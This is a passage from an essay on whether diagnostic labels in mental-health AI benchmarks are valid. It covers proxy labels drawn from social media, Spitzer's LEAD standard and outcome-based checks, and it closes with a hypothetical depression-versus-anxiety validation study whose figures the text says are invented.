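All three classifiers did well on new data of the kind they were trained on. Ernala and colleagues then tested them on 88 patients clinically diagnosed with schizophrenia and on a comparison group. All three did poorly, and significantly worse than a classifier trained on patients. The one based on followers did worst, which is understandable because a support organisation's followers include relatives and professionals.

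The classifier trained on clinician-checked labels did best of the three, even though it was trained on the fewest people, which is evidence in favour of clinician review. But it still failed on patients, although the two clinicians had agreed closely on which statements were genuine (kappa 0.81). They had judged whether a tweet was sincere, from 21 posts per person, and people who announce a diagnosis on Twitter may differ from people in a clinic. Some of the drop in performance may also have come from differences in the data, because the proxy labels all came from Twitter while the study also used Facebook, and the patients had posted far more.

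Proxy labels remain common. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) reports that large sets of clinical diagnoses linked to social media are still not readily available, and *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists reliance on proxies among the field's usual limitations. PsyCoTalk brought proxy labels into LLM benchmarks, since its patients are based on Reddit users who said they had been diagnosed. Nobody has published a test like Ernala's for LingxiDiagBench, MentalBench or PsyCoTalk. In such a test, models trained on the benchmark's cases would diagnose patients whose own diagnoses were based on more than a routine visit. LingxiDiagBench came closest by testing on real outpatients, but their labels came from the same hospital as the records used to create its synthetic cases.

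### Spitzer's LEAD standard

A test like Ernala's is only as good as the patients' diagnoses. In "Are clinicians still necessary?" (1983), Robert Spitzer proposed a standard for making diagnoses as good as possible, which he called LEAD (longitudinal, expert, all data). Expert clinicians follow a patient over time and then make a diagnosis using everything they have learned, including what relatives say and how treatment went. LEAD leaves the final decision to clinicians, although *Does method matter?* describes Spitzer's paper as a polemic in favour of standardised assessment.

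In *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist*, doctors at a Swedish clinic held semi-structured interviews with young patients and their parents. Assessors later reviewed each diagnosis using the patient's records, which had to cover at least six more months and include either three further visits, important information from a teacher, or an assessment by a senior clinician. On average, the records added 1.2 years of new information.

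The LEAD method would correct some mistakes that blind labelling can't. The woman whose brother mentioned an earlier manic episode would get the right diagnosis if anyone had recorded his remark at a later visit. Agreement between diagnosticians using the method can also be excellent. In *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire*, two senior researchers independently made LEAD diagnoses for 30 randomly chosen cases, with a kappa of 0.92 for depressive disorders.

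LEAD has its own problems. The Swedish assessors could see the original interview, which may have influenced them. They also used the outcome of treatment to make the diagnosis, so the same outcome can't be used as evidence that the diagnosis was right. Wiebel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between their model and a LEAD assessment by two or three psychotherapists. But the psychotherapists' information included participants' own written descriptions, so some of the correlation may come from the model and the psychotherapists reading the same words.

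Researchers have not used LEAD much. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair* searched for LEAD studies of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder but found so few that it had to compare other methods. It calls LEAD the "missing gold standard".

Checking diagnoses against patients' full records doesn't have to be expensive if the records already exist. In *Using data linkage to electronic patient records*, a psychiatrist checked diagnoses in English hospital statistics by reviewing each patient's entire electronic record and completing a symptom checklist. A hospital that supplies notes to a benchmark could do the same for a few hundred patients.

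### Following the patients

The strongest evidence for a label's validity comes from later events that played no part in the diagnosis. Psychiatric researchers have collected such evidence for decades. In *Impact of parental history of substance use disorders*, interviewers saw people with anxiety disorders once or twice a year for up to twelve years and rated the severity of each disorder for every week in between.

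Hardly anyone evaluates medical AI against patient outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid examined a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of LLMs and found only 16 reusable benchmarks that dealt with treatment and used real patients' outcomes as the correct answer. Of the 789 evaluations nominally about treatment, 88.9% relied on guidelines or human opinion.

Patient outcomes are hard to use as a test of a diagnostic label because they depend on many things besides the diagnosis. A depressed patient may recover because of a drug or a new job, or because most episodes of depression eventually end. Randomized trials address some of this confounding, but they often exclude complicated patients and mainly show average effects. A single patient's outcome can also be weak evidence. If a clinician rates a patient's suicide risk as high and the patient survives, the rating may still have been correct.

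These objections rule out using an outcome as the answer key for a single case, but outcomes can still be compared between groups. Nobody can tell from one patient's recovery whether she had depression, but if 200 people labelled with depression fare no differently from 200 labelled with anxiety, something is wrong with the labels.

Labels need validating only once, and hospitals have years of old records, so the time outcomes take is a smaller obstacle than it seems for a company that releases a new model every few months. Privacy is a more serious obstacle. Safe-Psych, for example, has no link to its patients' later care. Kaul and Khurshid reply that developers already train medical models on sensitive patient data, and that researchers can learn about treatment effects from groups without exposing individuals. They concede that most medical record databases are too fragmented for training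 large models, but this matters less for validating a label, which takes hundreds of patients rather than millions.

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort health questions by topic, purpose and other features, then asked two physicians whether the results were reasonable. They argue that this was the most relevant check because no gold standard existed. That is convincing for their purpose, because whether a question is about diabetes depends on little more than how a sensible reader understands it. But a diagnosis is also a claim about the patient, which a sensible reader of the text can get wrong.

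Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the final judges of matters such as empathy, but they doubt that labelling draws on all of a clinician's knowledge. In a later version of HealthBench for medical professionals, they traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on clinical facts or decisions to a guideline or similar document. Large studies of practice suggest that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Ignorance explains some of that gap, but some may reflect experience that doctors use with patients and leave out when filling in a form. Psychiatrists who label benchmark cases may likewise rely on the diagnostic manual.

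### A study of one depression label

Suppose a benchmark consists of transcripts of first consultations, and its builders want to show that the label "depression" identifies people who have depression rather than an anxiety disorder. The two are hard to distinguish because they share most of their genetic risk. But doctors often prescribe the same drugs for both, so treatment is less likely to explain a difference in outcomes. The figures below are invented, but a study of this size is feasible.

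1. **Sample.** Three hospitals in different regions invite every new adult outpatient, including those whose diagnosis is unclear. Everyone completes a depression questionnaire and has a thyroid test. Recruitment continues until 250 patients have the label "depression" and 250 have the label "anxiety disorder". The researchers also follow patients with both labels or neither, and report on them separately.
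2. **Blind raters.** Two psychiatrists from elsewhere read each transcript without seeing the hospital's diagnosis, the test results or each other's answers. A third settles disagreements. The researchers publish kappa for each disorder, and the patients' own doctors never see the labels.
3. **Follow-up.** Interviewers who don't know the labels see the patients every six months for two years and rate their symptoms week by week. If a fifth of the patients drop out, 200 remain in each group.
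4. **Final diagnosis.** A panel makes a LEAD diagnosis from everything except the first transcript and the raters' labels. The researchers then score each model against both the labels and the panel's diagnoses.

Before the study starts, the researchers publish a prediction that 50% of the patients labelled with depression will have an episode of depression in the second year, compared with 35% of those labelled with anxiety. If the prediction is correct, a study of this size has about an 87% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

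If the figures were 42% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 12 percentage points. That would exclude the predicted 15 points, so the label would have failed its main test even if kappa between the raters was 0.90. It would also count against the label if the groups differed as predicted but the difference disappeared among patients with the same questionnaire score at the start, because the two psychiatrists' label would then predict no more than a nine-question form. And if the thyroid tests found the cause of the symptoms in 60 of the 250 patients labelled with depression, that would show that both raters had used the same faulty rule.

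A good result would still leave one doubt, because the interviewers would use the same criteria as the raters to recognise an episode of depression. A second study could reduce this doubt by randomly assigning patients with either label to a psychotherapy designed for depression or one designed for anxiety, and measuring how soon they returned to work. If the label made no difference to which therapy worked better, it would be of little use for choosing between them.
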